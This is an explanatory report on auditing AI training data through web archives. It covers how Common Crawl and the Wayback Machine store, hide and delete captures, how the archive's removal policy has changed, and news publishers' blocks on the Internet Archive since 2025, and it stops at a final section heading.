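# Withdrawn web pages and the auditing of AI training data: what the Wayback Machine keeps, hides and loses

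## What would an outsider need to know to trace a model's web text?

A large language model is a program that produces text after training on an enormous amount of existing text, much of it from the public web. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that documents its models unusually openly, took about three quarters of one recent model's main training text from web pages, according to its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). Most developers publish far less about their sources, so an outsider has to piece together whether a particular page went into a particular model. Trying to establish which texts, from which sources, went into a model's training is called a provenance audit.

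Tracing a model's web text is harder once a publisher has rewritten or deleted the page, or closed the site to automated visitors. Any copy that remains is then in a web archive. The two archives that matter most here are the Wayback Machine and Common Crawl. The Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit in San Francisco, is a public website where anyone can enter a web address and see dated copies of the page. It opened in 2001 and passed a trillion archived pages in 2025. Common Crawl, also a nonprofit, publishes its copies as bulk downloads. Search Engine Journal reported that a Mozilla audit found that 64% of the language models released between 2019 and 2023 had trained on Common Crawl data in some form.

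Rights holders want audits because the result may decide whether they can ask for a license fee or sue. Regulators want to check what developers declare. Researchers worry that a test's questions may have leaked into the training text, in which case a model's score on that test partly measures memory. Reflection AI, which developed the model Beam, states in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it cleaned all its training data of overlap with the private code and web text it uses to check the model, but nobody without the data can confirm this.

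Developers seldom explain why they withhold the data. Competition is probably one reason. Reflection uses a proprietary program to read web pages and does not name its outside data suppliers, and Anthropic describes the training data of its Claude Mythos 5 model as a "proprietary mix". Contracts with suppliers may also forbid disclosure. A full list of pages would identify people who might sue, and releasing the text would mean republishing other people's copyrighted work.

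### How a web page becomes training text

A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically and collects their contents. Crawlers usually identify themselves by name, such as CCBot for Common Crawl, GPTBot for OpenAI and ClaudeBot for Anthropic. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to say which pages crawlers may visit, and they can admit one crawler while refusing another. Following the file is voluntary, so an operator who ignores it can still collect the pages unless the site also refuses the crawler's connection.

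When an archive's crawler visits a page, the archive stores what the server sent, along with the date and time. This stored copy is called a capture. Archives pack captures into WARC files, the standard format for bulk storage, and keep a capture index that lists which pages they hold and for which dates. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a single Common Crawl release of 2.14 billion pages, gathered in two weeks and stored in 100,000 WARC files that take up about 85 tebibytes compressed. Each file holds about 21,000 pages on average, so finding one article without the index would take a lot of computing.

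Common Crawl's documentation page *CDXJ Index* explains a real entry, which records a capture of one of the organization's own pages at 19:21:09 on October 16, 2025. The entry gives the name of the WARC file, the point in the file where the capture begins (byte 160,581,106) and its length (12,695 bytes). With those three values, anyone can download just that part of the file and read the page as the crawler received it. The entry also includes a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the content that changes if a single character changes. Two captures of this page, taken two days apart, have different digests, so something in the page's code differed, though it may have been a script or a date stamp rather than the wording.

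The Wayback Machine has a similar index, but the programming notebook *Comparing CDX APIs* shows that its public results include a capture's address, timestamp and digest, but not the name of the file that stores it or its position in that file. An outsider therefore has to read the capture through the Wayback Machine's website, and can do so only while the Internet Archive chooses to show it.

A developer who downloads Common Crawl's files first has to separate the article from the menus, advertisements and code around it. Common Crawl provides plain text in WET files, described in its *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024), but many developers instead run their own extraction software on the WARC files. The choice affects the extracted text. Reflection reports that open-source extractors often corrupt or drop mathematics and code, so it built its own.

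Filtering and deduplication then discard most of the material. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam and adult sites, odd lengths, strange characters, internal repetition and languages other than English left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The final training mix contained 3.15 billion, about one in eighty of the starting number. The starting number counts many captures of the same page, so any one article had a better chance of being included than that. Removing exact copies also shrank *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset built from twelve years of Common Crawl, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

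The training corpus consists of the remaining web text, code, scientific papers and other sources. The developer trains a base model on it, usually trains that model further on smaller selected sets, and then deploys a version to the public.

### The five facts

A complete provenance audit has to establish each of these:

1. The page carried this text on this date.
2. A crawler collected it.
3. The text survived filtering.
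4. The developer used the resulting corpus for this model.
5. The deployed version descends from that training.

A local newspaper might publish an article about a ferry contract on March 4, 2024, and delete it in June 2025. A year later, its editor might suspect that a commercial chatbot was trained on the article.

Newspapers correct articles after publication, so a dated capture is better evidence of what readers saw than a draft the editor may still have. The Wayback Machine puts the date in the address of each capture. In an example from Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine*, the digits 20000229123340 stand for February 29, 2000, at 12:33 and 40 seconds. If the archive lacks a linked page for the chosen date, the Wayback Machine substitutes the nearest date it has, or even the live page. Someone who clicks through from the newspaper's archived front page may therefore land on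 a later version of the article and not notice unless they check the address.

A Wayback capture shows that the article was public, but not that any AI developer had it. To show that, the editor needs a record of a crawler whose collection reached the developer, such as an entry in Common Crawl's index or a visit from GPTBot in the newspaper's server logs. A missing entry proves little. Common Crawl (2026) explains in *Measuring Crawled Coverage of a Website in Common Crawl* that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change. An article that nobody edited after March 2024 could therefore appear in one crawl and be absent from the next ten. No index covers all the crawls, so the editor has to search them one by one. Even a page that turns up may be incomplete, because Common Crawl cuts off long pages (at 1 mebibyte until March 2025, at 5 since then). Some collections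 have no public index. Reflection's 245 billion raw pages, for example, came partly from Common Crawl and partly from those unnamed suppliers.

Even if the editor finds the article in Common Crawl, whether it got through filtering depends on rules that vary widely between developers. Reflection applied a widely used set of filters to the science, code and mathematics pages it had kept, and found that they would have thrown out 80 to 88% of that text. So running the ferry article through one developer's published filters gives only weak evidence about whether it is in another developer's corpus. The corpus itself, if the developer has released it, or the developer's processing records would be good evidence.

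Finding the article in a corpus doesn't show that this model trained on it. Even for Olmo 3, the most open case, the Allen Institute released only a reconstruction of what the training runs sampled. It includes every document that contributed at least one token (a word or piece of a word), so the ferry article could be listed even if the model saw only its first paragraph. For closed models, the evidence consists of developers' statements, internal records that a court may order them to produce, and tests on the model itself, such as membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training corpus.

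Developers' statements about training data are usually too coarse to show whether a particular page was used. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports using Common Crawl data up to October 2025, which covers the whole time the ferry article was online but doesn't establish whether it was included. European Union law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* confirms that the company obtained private datasets from third parties but names none of them. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 (2026) gives a collection period of March 2024 to July 2026 and lists sources including "most forms of publicly available online data", a description that fits the ferry article and most of the open web.

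Finally, an outsider would need to know how the trained model relates to the product. Developers sometimes state this directly. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model with different safeguards, so evidence about the training of one also applies to the other. In other cases, the product changes while its name stays the same. OpenAI notes in the system card for GPT-5.6, the document that accompanies the model's release, that it is "continually iterating" on its models and that results from recent snapshots may differ slightly from those it published earlier. An editor who repeats a test six months later may be testing a different version, and only the developer's version records would show whether the model had changed. Details of the ferry contract could also reach a model whose own corpus never contained the article, since Anthropic lists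 text generated by other models among its training sources.

### Three questions that people confuse

An outsider would need to know whether the model was trained on the text, which site the developer took it from, and whether that site permitted collection at the time. Disputes about training data often treat these as one question, but each needs its own evidence.

If the chatbot can reproduce the ferry article at length, the text was very likely in its training data, but that does not show where the text came from. A news aggregator may have copied the article, or a reader may have pasted it into a forum. A developer may also have used proxy scraping, which means collecting a publisher's text from an archive instead of the publisher's own site. Deduplication can then remove the record of the original source from the corpus. When the Olmo 3 team found nearly identical documents on several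 sites, it kept the one with the latest crawl date. If an aggregator's copy had entered Common Crawl a month after the newspaper's, the corpus would contain the newspaper's words under the aggregator's address.

Permission depends on the date and on the crawler. Common Crawl stores sites' robots.txt files with each crawl, as the file list from Paris and colleagues shows, so an auditor can look up the rules the newspaper set for CCBot in March 2024 instead of relying on today's. Those rules may still not answer the editor's question, because OpenAI also trains on public web datasets that others have collected. In its *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, OpenAI describes applying robots.txt signals for GPTBot to these datasets "where those signals are available". A newspaper that admitted CCBot and refused GPTBot would have to know whether OpenAI had such a signal for its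 site, and from what date. An open robots.txt is also not a license. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater*, a US court held in 2013 that the news agency's failure to use the file had not given a media-monitoring company the right to copy its stories.

### Four kinds of withdrawal

Deleting the ferry article from the newspaper's site leaves every archived copy in place. Withdrawing it from an archive is a separate step that can take four forms.

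| Form | What happens | What it hides | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl block | The site asks or forces an archive's crawler to stop making new captures | The wording and collection of later pages and later versions | Earlier captures |
| Playback exclusion | The archive stops showing captures to the public, whether or not it keeps them | The wording on a given date, and often whether a capture exists | The capture, in the archive's storage |
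| Removal from an index | The archive takes the entry out of its lookup table | That a crawler collected the page, and the way to its wording | The capture, inside a WARC file |
| Deletion | The archive destroys the stored capture | The wording and the collection, permanently at that archive | Copies that others downloaded earlier |

A crawl block is the easiest to detect, because the site usually states it in robots.txt. The BBC blocks CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, and Search Engine Journal counted three records from bbc.com in the entire July 2026 crawl. A block that the ferry newspaper imposed in 2025 would not affect a capture from 2024.

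Playback exclusion is much harder to recognize from outside. The Internet Archive reviews requests from site owners and may stop showing their pages. According to *Wayback Machine APIs* (Internet Archive, 2013), its lookup service for programmers returns the same empty answer for a page it never archived and for one that is "currently not accessible". An editor who gets that answer cannot tell whether the capture is hidden or never existed, perhaps because the crawler missed the article or could not get past a password.

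When a capture is removed from Common Crawl's index, anyone who kept an older copy of the index still has the record's file name, position and length, and can fetch it if the WARC file is unchanged. Everyone else would have to search the WARC files. Deleting the capture itself prevents people from getting it from the archive, but deletion can be slow and partial. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that more than six months after a rights holders' group requested deletion, Common Crawl's attorney wrote that about half the content was gone. Deletion also doesn't remove the copies that AI developers had already downloaded.

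These acts can stop an outsider from investigating what the developer filtered, what it trained on and which version it released, even though they don't change the developer's own records. A search of a released corpus or a test on a model generally starts from the exact wording of the page. If the newspaper kept no copy of the ferry article and the archives no longer show one, the editor doesn't have that wording to search for or test with.

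## What happens when a site owner asks the Wayback Machine to remove pages?

A newspaper that deletes an article may also want the archived copies gone. In the Wayback Machine's early years, the newspaper could hide them itself by adding two lines to a file on its own server. Now it has to write to the Internet Archive, show that it controlled the site at the time, and wait for staff to decide. If they agree, the public can no longer open the copies. The archive's instructions for site owners don't specify whether it then keeps or destroys them. An auditor needs to know, because a court or a cooperative owner may get a copy reopened only if the archive has kept it.

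### How a site's current robots.txt hid its old pages

Kimpton (2006), writing on the Internet Archive's behalf, explained the original removal method in *Written Response to Section 4, Section 108*. A site owner added a rule to robots.txt barring future visits by a crawler called ia_archiver, then entered the site's address in an online form. The crawler belonged to Alexa Internet, an Amazon subsidiary that had donated most of the pages the archive then held. The archive chose to apply the rule to earlier captures too, removing all of them from public view.

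According to the blog inkdroid, the crawler read robots.txt to decide what to collect, and the Wayback Machine read it again to decide what visitors could see. The second check used the site's current file, not the one in force when the crawler captured the page. A rule added in 2010 could therefore hide a page captured in 1999, even if the site had allowed crawlers then.

This arrangement suited site owners who wanted their own pages hidden, but in 2002 lawyers for the Church of Scientology wanted other people's pages hidden. In *exclusions from the Wayback Machine*, a forum post written for the archive, Jeff (2002) reported that the lawyers had "asserted ownership of materials" in the Wayback Machine and that the archive had removed those materials.

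Several owners of the missing sites replied within two days. Andreas Heldal-Lund, the author of xenu.net, had never asked for a removal, but the Wayback Machine showed visitors a message saying he had. Nobody had informed him or shown him the lawyers' request. Another owner, posting as ChrisO, wrote that his site consisted of his own essays and public reports by governments and parliaments. He pointed out that the archive had not offered him the procedure that US copyright law provides for contesting such claims.

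Less than three months later, the Internet Archive and a group of archivists, librarians and lawyers met at the University of California, Berkeley, and drafted recommendations known as the Oakland Archive Policy. The policy, which Kimpton appended in full to her submission, treats a removal request differently depending on who makes it.

Owners of private sites could remove their material by adding a rule to robots.txt, which also proved that they controlled the site. Archivists would not make these requests public but should "retain copies of all removal requests", meaning the letters, not the web pages.

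Copyright claims from third parties called for more checking and publicity. The archivist should find out whether the original page was still online, notify the site's webmaster, tell searchers that pages were missing, and try to publish the claim through Chilling Effects, a public collection of takedown demands. In the Scientology case, anyone who followed these steps would have found xenu.net still online and its owner ready to object. The archivist should generally refuse requests from people who merely disliked a page's politics or religion.

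So if the ferry newspaper had hidden its article under this policy, the public would have had no notice of it, though the archive might have had a letter on file. Even the letter is uncertain, because the archive said it had "more or less adopted" the recommendations as guidelines for its first decade or so, in a statement that Gizmodo's *When the Internet Archive Forgets* printed in 2018. An owner who used only robots.txt may never have written a letter.

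### What changed in 2017

The backward-looking rule let people hide the archived pages of sites they had nothing to do with. When a business closed and its domain name lapsed, whoever bought the name often put up a robots.txt file refusing all crawlers, and the old business's entire history disappeared from the Wayback Machine. In *Robots.txt meant for search engines don’t work well for web archives*, a blog post of April 2017, the Internet Archive said it received inquiries and complaints about such sites "almost daily". One commenter could no longer see his own old website for this reason.

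The archive said in the post that it had stopped checking robots.txt for US government and military sites, both when collecting pages and when showing them, and that it was "looking to do this more broadly". Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, wrote in the comments that site owners could still email to have content removed.

The Wayback Machine was still hiding pages in response to robots.txt in early 2018, although The Intercept (2023) treats 2017 as the year in which emailed requests replaced it. In December 2017, lawyers for the US journalist Joy Reid asked the Internet Archive to take down her old blog, alleging that somebody had inserted fraudulent posts. The archive found no sign of tampering in its captures and refused. In February 2018, according to Vice, someone in Reid's circle added a robots.txt rule to the live blog, and the archive's software automatically hid the captures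 from public view. This was ten months after the announcement, but Rhizome's *Web Archives’ Photoshop Moment* described it as the archive's policy at the time.

The Internet Archive does not seem to have announced when this stopped, or whether it has stopped completely. Its current help page still lists a robots.txt file as one reason it may have excluded a site. But the page also includes advice to install the toolbar from Alexa Internet, which Amazon closed in 2022, so some of the text is years out of date. In Archiveteam's *Talk:List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine* (2020), a volunteer noted in 2024 that the question-and-answer site Quora had begun with a robots.txt block and now had a manual exclusion.

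An owner who wants to hide old captures today probably has to ask the archive. Anyone with a long-archived website could check this by adding the old robots.txt rule and seeing whether the site's past captures disappear. Robots.txt can still prevent some new captures. Archive-It, the archive's subscription service for libraries and other institutions, gives its users a report of the pages its crawler skipped because of the file.

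### How a request works now

To request removal, a site owner emails the Internet Archive the pages' URLs, the period to exclude, and the period when they controlled the site, according to the archive's *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?* Staff review the request, but the archive makes no promises about the outcome. Copyright claims and requests about intimate images published without consent go through separate channels.

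Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request*, the form for owners, defines control as having held, during the relevant period, the domain name, the account with the web host, or the social media account that posted the material. Each form covers one domain or one account, and the archive asks requesters not to send screenshots as proof. The archive also warns that being named on a page is typically not enough, so a ferry operator named in the newspaper's article could not expect to get it hidden on that ground alone.

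Two of these requirements matter for later audits. The requester must have controlled the site during the period in question, so someone who buys a lapsed domain should no longer be able to hide the previous owner's pages. The requester must also name the period, so the archive can hide some years and leave others open. The ferry newspaper could ask the archive to exclude March 2024 to June 2025, when the article was online, and a visitor would still find the paper's pages from other years.

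The archive does not explain in these instructions how it weighs a request from someone who meets the conditions. In 2017 it refused a request from Reid's lawyers, partly because she was a journalist and the blog was journalistic. Outsiders cannot tell how typical that decision was.

### Does the archive keep what it hides?

The evidence is good for the years when the Wayback Machine followed robots.txt. In *Retroactive Robots Exclusion at the Wayback Machine*, a blogger describes using robots.txt to block some outdated addresses on his site so that crawlers would stop requesting them repeatedly. He later found that this had made an archived game review unreadable. When he changed the file, the capture was readable again.

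A lawsuit showed the same thing by accident. Healthcare Advocates, a patient advocacy company, added a robots.txt block on July 7 or 8, 2003, during a dispute with a rival. The block should have hidden the company's archived pages, but it failed, and the rival's law firm opened them on July 9. Out-Law News reported that a US judge did not consider this hacking. The captures clearly still existed after the block was added, though only a day or two had passed.

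*Netbula v. Chordiant* (2009) is better evidence that the archive keeps the pages it hides. Chordiant, a software company, wanted old pages from Netbula's website for its defense, but Netbula's robots.txt file was hiding them. Netbula objected that Chordiant should subpoena the archive instead. An archive employee then swore that producing the pages without a change to robots.txt would involve considerable expense and disruption. Magistrate Judge Howard Lloyd ordered Netbula to lift its block temporarily so that Chordiant could retrieve them. The employee's statement is about as close as the archive has come to confirming that it keeps hidden pages, since it could not have produced them at any expense unless it still had them.

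It is harder to tell whether the archive keeps captures that it excludes manually. Archiveteam, a volunteer group that saves websites at risk of disappearing, lists 43 addresses that the archive excluded and later reopened, at least in part (*List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine/Former exclusions*). If captures from before an exclusion reappear when it ends, the archive must have kept them or obtained copies from another organization's crawl. For most of these sites, the volunteers didn't record what reappeared.

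| Site | What the volunteers recorded | Earliest capture visible after reopening |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | Open in July 2015, hidden in August 2022, open again by August 2023 | Not recorded |
| RuneScape | Hidden in May 2014 and January 2019, probably open again from early 2022 | Not recorded |
| xenu.net | Hidden in 2002, open again by February 2024 | Not recorded |
| GamingOnLinux | Captures from March 2011 onward before the exclusion, open again by October 2024 | April 2024 |
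| Snopes | Online since perhaps 1994, open again by February 2024 | October 2021 |
| The Pioneer Woman | Online by 2012, open again by February 2024 | September 2023 |
| Turn Off the Lights | Online by 2014, open again by February 2024 | 2021 |
| Blake Masters | Hidden in 2018, open again by February 2024 | November 2019 |
| Leverage Research | Open again by February 2024 | January 2022 |

The list does not show that old captures return, although people often want to cite the first three rows as proof. A reader could check this for Tom's Hardware by looking for a 2010 capture on the Wayback Machine's calendar. Many of the reopening dates are also imprecise. Most entries are dated February 26, 2024, evidently the day someone rechecked the list, so the archive may have reopened xenu.net many years earlier.

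In all six cases where the volunteers noted the earliest visible capture, older captures appear to be missing. The clearest case is GamingOnLinux. Another archive holds a copy, saved in November 2013, of a Wayback Machine page showing a capture of the site from March 14, 2011. The public can now see no captures from before April 4, 2024, so at least one capture, and presumably thirteen years of them, is no longer publicly available on the Wayback Machine.

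Even so, the archive may not have destroyed these captures. The owner may have asked it to replace a total exclusion with one that covers only the earlier years. The volunteers call Snopes's early captures "removed" on one page, but Archiveteam's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine/Time exclusions* puts Snopes among the sites whose captures are "hidden and inaccessible". The volunteers see only the public website, so neither description is evidence about what is in storage. They also had more reason to note a date when something was missing, so six out of six is weak evidence about the other 37 sites.

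In 2018, a court came close to addressing this question. The clothing company Levi Strauss was pursuing a claim in Belgium against New Yorker, a German retail chain, over the stitching on jeans pockets. New Yorker reported selling 3,507 pairs with the disputed design, but Levi Strauss suspected it had sold millions. Levi Strauss looked for New Yorker's old web pages to support its estimate and found that the Wayback Machine had excluded newyorker.de.

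The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in *In re Ex Parte Application of Levi Strauss & Co* (2018), allowed Levi Strauss to subpoena the archive. The company could ask whether New Yorker had requested the exclusion and demand any history that "still exists even though it has been hidden from public view". If New Yorker contested the subpoena, the archive had to preserve the information until the court ruled. The wording leaves open whether any such history existed. The archive had not yet responded, and what it eventually produced, if anything, does not appear to be public.

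Levi Strauss could not simply have bought a certified copy. In 2013 the Internet Archive sold printouts with a sworn statement of authenticity for $250 plus $20 a page, but customers had to supply the full address that a browser displays when the capture is open, which they could not get from a capture that nobody could open.

The archive has described removal inconsistently. Kimpton wrote of removing a site "from access", which suggests hiding it. The 2002 forum post refers to removing material from the Wayback Machine, while the terms of use that an Archiveteam contributor quoted in 2024 refer to removing it from "the Collections", which sounds more like deletion. A commenter on the archive's 2017 post, Andre Borie, asked whether the archive kept the original data for blocked sites. Graham replied to several other comments, but no answer to Borie's question appears.

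The archive probably also keeps most of what it excludes by hand. Deleting one capture means rewriting the WARC file it shares with many others, whereas hiding it takes only an entry on a blocklist. An organization that complains about the cost of reviewing requests is likely to prefer the method that takes less work. The archive may well delete some captures, such as intimate images or pages covered by a court order. It has not published a retention period, and an auditor should not count on any particular capture still being there.

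### What a visitor can tell from a missing page

Visitors who enter an excluded address see a notice, which the web developer Stefan Judis reproduces: "Sorry. This URL has been excluded from the Wayback Machine." If the address has no captures, they see a different message, that the site has not archived the page. Visitors can therefore distinguish the two cases, but users of the archive's lookup service cannot.

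An exclusion notice shows that the archive has decided not to display the address, but not who asked. When Gizmodo got the same notice while looking for an old blog post, a spokesman explained that a company's business manager had filed a copyright claim. The notice also doesn't prove that a capture exists, since an owner can ask the archive to exclude a site before it has collected anything.

If the Wayback Machine shows no archived copy of the ferry article, a robots.txt rule may have stopped its crawler, or the article may have had no links leading to it, making it what the archive calls an orphan page. An outside reader cannot tell from this result alone which explanation is correct.

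Exclusions that cover only certain years are the most misleading, because the rest of the site stays open and the calendar just has a gap. Levi Strauss got the exclusion notice for newyorker.de, but on some other New Yorker sites it found only unexplained gaps between 2007 and 2016. It had to ask the court for permission to find out whether an exclusion request had caused them.

Comparing pages can still help an auditor judge whether a page was excluded or never captured. If every page of the ferry newspaper lacks captures before the same date, an exclusion is a good guess, especially if the paper was well known and long established. If one article is missing but others from the same week are there, the crawler more likely missed it, although the owner could have asked to remove only that address.

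The calendar's colors also help a little. A blue dot marks a capture where the newspaper's server delivered the page, and an orange dot marks an error, such as a missing page. An orange dot in July 2025 with nothing before it would mean the crawler reached the article's address after the newspaper had deleted it, but the blank months before July would still be ambiguous.

As far as outsiders seem to know, there is no official list to check such guesses against. In the 2002 forum thread, a user called Bedford proposed a page listing each blocked site, with the date, who had asked for the block and why. The Oakland policy took the opposite approach to owners' requests, and nothing like Bedford's page appears to have followed, though the idea still has supporters.

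That leaves Archiveteam's volunteer list. When someone asked how it grows, a contributor answered, "By stumbling over blocked links like you did." Judis counted about 3,800 sites on it and assumed that all their owners had opted out, but no one can tell from the list whether they had.

The list cannot provide a removal rate either, because its 3,800 sites are only the exclusions that volunteers happened to notice, most likely on sites that many people visit. A small newspaper could have its whole archive hidden for years before anyone tried to open a page and thought to report it. The list also counts sites, so it would miss a newspaper that had hidden a single article. Dividing 3,800 by the more than 350 million sites whose homepages the Wayback Machine's site search covers would give about one excluded site in 92,000, but that figure would leave out both kinds of missed removal.

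### Should the archive agree to remove pages?

The best reasons for agreeing to remove pages involve people who never meant their writing to be kept forever. One commenter on the 2017 announcement had a résumé on his personal website that included his phone number, and he did not want a permanent public copy. The writer of the blog mike.pub (2017) objected that an archive that ignored its authors' wishes would preserve their errors and juvenile mistakes. The danger is sometimes much greater, as in 2016, when the Daily Beast withdrew an article that had exposed gay Olympic athletes and the archive took down its copy to protect them.

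Avoiding lawsuits is a more practical reason to agree to removals. The activist Suzanne Shell had posted terms on her website charging $5,000 for each page copied. The archive removed her pages when she demanded it, but she still claimed $100,000 for the copying it had already done (Stanford CIS, 2007). The two sides settled in April 2007. Although removing the pages didn't prevent a court case in this instance, agreeing to a removal costs a small nonprofit far less than going to court.

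However, the pages people most want removed are often the ones others most need to see. The Scientology exclusions hid criticism of the church at its request, although the critics objected. Judis worries about companies removing evidence of price increases or of promised features they never delivered. Gizmodo Australia complained in 2018 that the archive "doesn’t really fight takedown requests", although the archive had resisted Reid's.

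The current form deals with the Scientology problem fairly well, because the church's lawyers could not have shown that they controlled xenu.net, though they could still have tried the separate channel for copyright claims. It does much less to restrict companies, because a firm that has always owned its domain can prove control as easily as a person with an embarrassing teenage blog. The archive's staff have only their own judgment to distinguish the two requests.

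Hiding a capture without deleting it addresses most of the privacy complaint and preserves the evidence for a court. But a researcher without a subpoena still can't see the capture, and some owners object to the archive having a copy at all. One of the 2017 commenters, who had marked his pages with an instruction not to archive them, told the archive that it shouldn't even have the files.

Inkdroid also predicted that ignoring robots.txt would backfire. Publishers who could no longer use it to keep the archive out would block the archive's connections at the server, where the public cannot see the rule, and an arms race would follow. By 2026 a growing number of news publishers were blocking the archive's crawlers, but according to the Internet Archive, the publishers said they were worried about AI companies.

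## What changes when news publishers block the Internet Archive?

Since 2025, several hundred news sites have tried to block the Internet Archive's crawlers. They say this is mainly because AI companies might take their articles from the Wayback Machine instead of paying for them. An article that one of these sites published in 2024 is probably still in the archive, but one from 2026 may never have been saved.

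### Who blocked the archive, and when

Reddit, a discussion site, announced on August 11, 2025 that it would block the Internet Archive, and news publishers later did the same. Peters reported in *Reddit will block the Internet Archive* that the Wayback Machine would be allowed to capture only Reddit's homepage, and no longer any posts, comments or user profiles. A visitor to the archive can now see which headlines were popular on Reddit on a given day but not what anyone wrote about them. Reddit had a financial interest in the block because it sells its text to Google and OpenAI. It also complained, on privacy grounds, that the archive did not respect users' decisions to delete what they had written.

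That same year USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett), the largest US newspaper chain, added two crawler names to its papers' robots.txt files to keep the archive out. The New York Times added one, archive.org_bot, at the end of 2025. The Times also confirmed that it was "hard blocking" the archive's crawlers, which means refusing their connections at the server. Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez of Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, first reported this in January 2026. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes their report at length.

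The Times had tried something similar in 2021, when it disallowed ia_archiver, the crawler of Alexa Internet. But according to The Intercept, Alexa had stopped supplying pages to the archive at the end of 2020, so the rule probably didn't keep any pages out of the archive.

According to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*, the Financial Times blocks every bot that tries to collect its paywalled articles, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Internet Archive. The Guardian negotiated a narrower arrangement with the archive. The Atlantic blocked the archive outright, and its chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, defended the decision in a video in April 2026. The Baltimore Banner worried instead that chatbots would cite the wrong source for its reporting, according to Hackaday (2026).

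By May, the great majority of the outlets limiting the Archive's access were local papers. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) found that five of the seven largest local news publishers in the United States owned sites that did so: USA Today Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. The hedge fund Alden Global Capital owns the last two, which are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in the same case as the Times.

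Some publishers have since switched from listing the crawlers they disallow to disallowing every bot they have not approved. Dow Jones made this change in May 2026 at The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch, as Deck (2026) reported in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* on November 24. The Journal permits more than 60 bots, including search engine crawlers and three of OpenAI's. OpenAI has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with News Corp, which owns Dow Jones. Reuters and Time have also adopted lists of approved bots.

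None of these publishers seems to have publicly reversed its block. In an earlier case, The Washington Post disallowed ia_archiver but had dropped the rule by 2023.

### What Nieman Lab counted

For the January count, Deck and Tameez used journalist Ben Welsh's database of robots.txt files from 1,167 news websites. The archive had not answered their questions about which crawlers it ran, so they searched the files for four crawler names that an outside tracking service associated with it. They found that 241 sites in nine countries disallowed at least one of the four.

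USA Today Co. owned 87% of the 241 sites with the rule but only 18% of the sites in Welsh's database. Both shares are about 210 sites, so nearly all of the company's papers in the database had the rule. Of the roughly 957 other sites, only about 31 (3%) had it. In May, Deck and Tameez put the company's share of the 241 at about 80%, which would raise the figure for the other sites to 5%. The January number therefore reflects one company's decision more than an industry-wide movement.

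The May count was 382 sites in ten countries. Of these, 93% were in the United States and 342 were local. heise online's *Fighting AI training* noted that the list included European media but none from Germany.

The counts of 241 and, four months later, 382 are not directly comparable because Deck and Tameez widened their search in between. They learned that the archive also used crawlers named Heritrix, so they added three versions of that name to their search. They also checked sites outside Welsh's database by hand. Some of the 141 additional sites may therefore have had their rules in place in January. Because the hand-checked sites were not sampled from any defined group, nobody can convert 382 into a percentage of news sites.

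Refusing all bots by default is a newer practice and still rare. Known Agents, a company that tracks bots, analyzed 1,000 leading English-language publishers and found that about 2% do this, many of them owned by News Corp.

### What each measure does to old and new captures

The publishers' measures have quite different effects on the archive's holdings.

| Measure | Example | New captures | Old captures |
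|---|---|---|---|
| Request in robots.txt | Most USA Today Co. papers | Stop only if the crawler follows the file | Probably stay visible |
| Server-level block | The New York Times | Stop, if the server recognizes the crawler | Stay visible unless the archive also excludes them |
| Removal from the programming interface and page viewer | The Guardian's articles | May continue out of public view | Hidden |
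| Playback exclusion | The Des Moines Register | The exclusion itself doesn't stop them | Hidden |

A robots.txt rule works only if the archive chooses to follow it. The archive announced in 2017 that it hoped to stop following these files more widely, but it also says it works with publishers, and it has not published a policy for news sites that outsiders could use to tell which rules it follows. The only way to find out what a newspaper's rule did is to look for captures made after the newspaper added it.

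A server-level block works without the archive's cooperation. The publisher's server identifies the crawler, for instance by its name or network address, and doesn't send it the page. The public can't see such a rule, so if the Times hadn't spoken to Nieman Lab about its block, an auditor who found no captures of a 2026 Times article would have had to guess why.

The Guardian removed its articles from the results people get when they search the Wayback Machine by web address, but left its homepages, topic pages and other landing pages there. It also removed itself from the Internet Archive's APIs, which let software request material automatically. Robert Hahn, who runs the paper's licensing business, thought AI companies would use the API to "suck out the IP" (intellectual property). He considered the ordinary Wayback Machine "less risky" because its pages are less neatly structured.

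It is unclear whether the archive still collects the Guardian's articles and keeps them out of view. Hahn described limits on what the archive shows, but Nieman Lab also described limits on the archive's "access to published articles", which could mean that collection has stopped. If the archive is still collecting the articles, a court order or a later agreement could make them readable again. Otherwise, they are missing from the archive, as the Times's are. In either case, an archived Guardian homepage can show that a headline was online on a certain day, but not the article's text.

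Most old captures of the Times were probably still open to the public in January 2026, since the paper's spokesperson complained then that the Wayback Machine "provides unfettered access to Times content". However, The Intercept found in 2023 that certain Times stories were unavailable in the Wayback Machine and inferred that the paper had asked for their exclusion one by one.

The effect of blocking differs among USA Today Co.'s papers. In January, entering the Des Moines Register's address in the Wayback Machine brought up a notice that the archive had excluded it, so its old captures were hidden along with any new ones. Nieman Lab wrote that "some" of the company's sites had taken stronger measures like this, and gave the Register as its example. The other sites share robots.txt rules, which should not hide old captures if the archive has stopped applying current rules to past ones. An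 auditor should still check the particular paper's address, since the company can request another exclusion at any time.

### Why the counts don't measure lost captures

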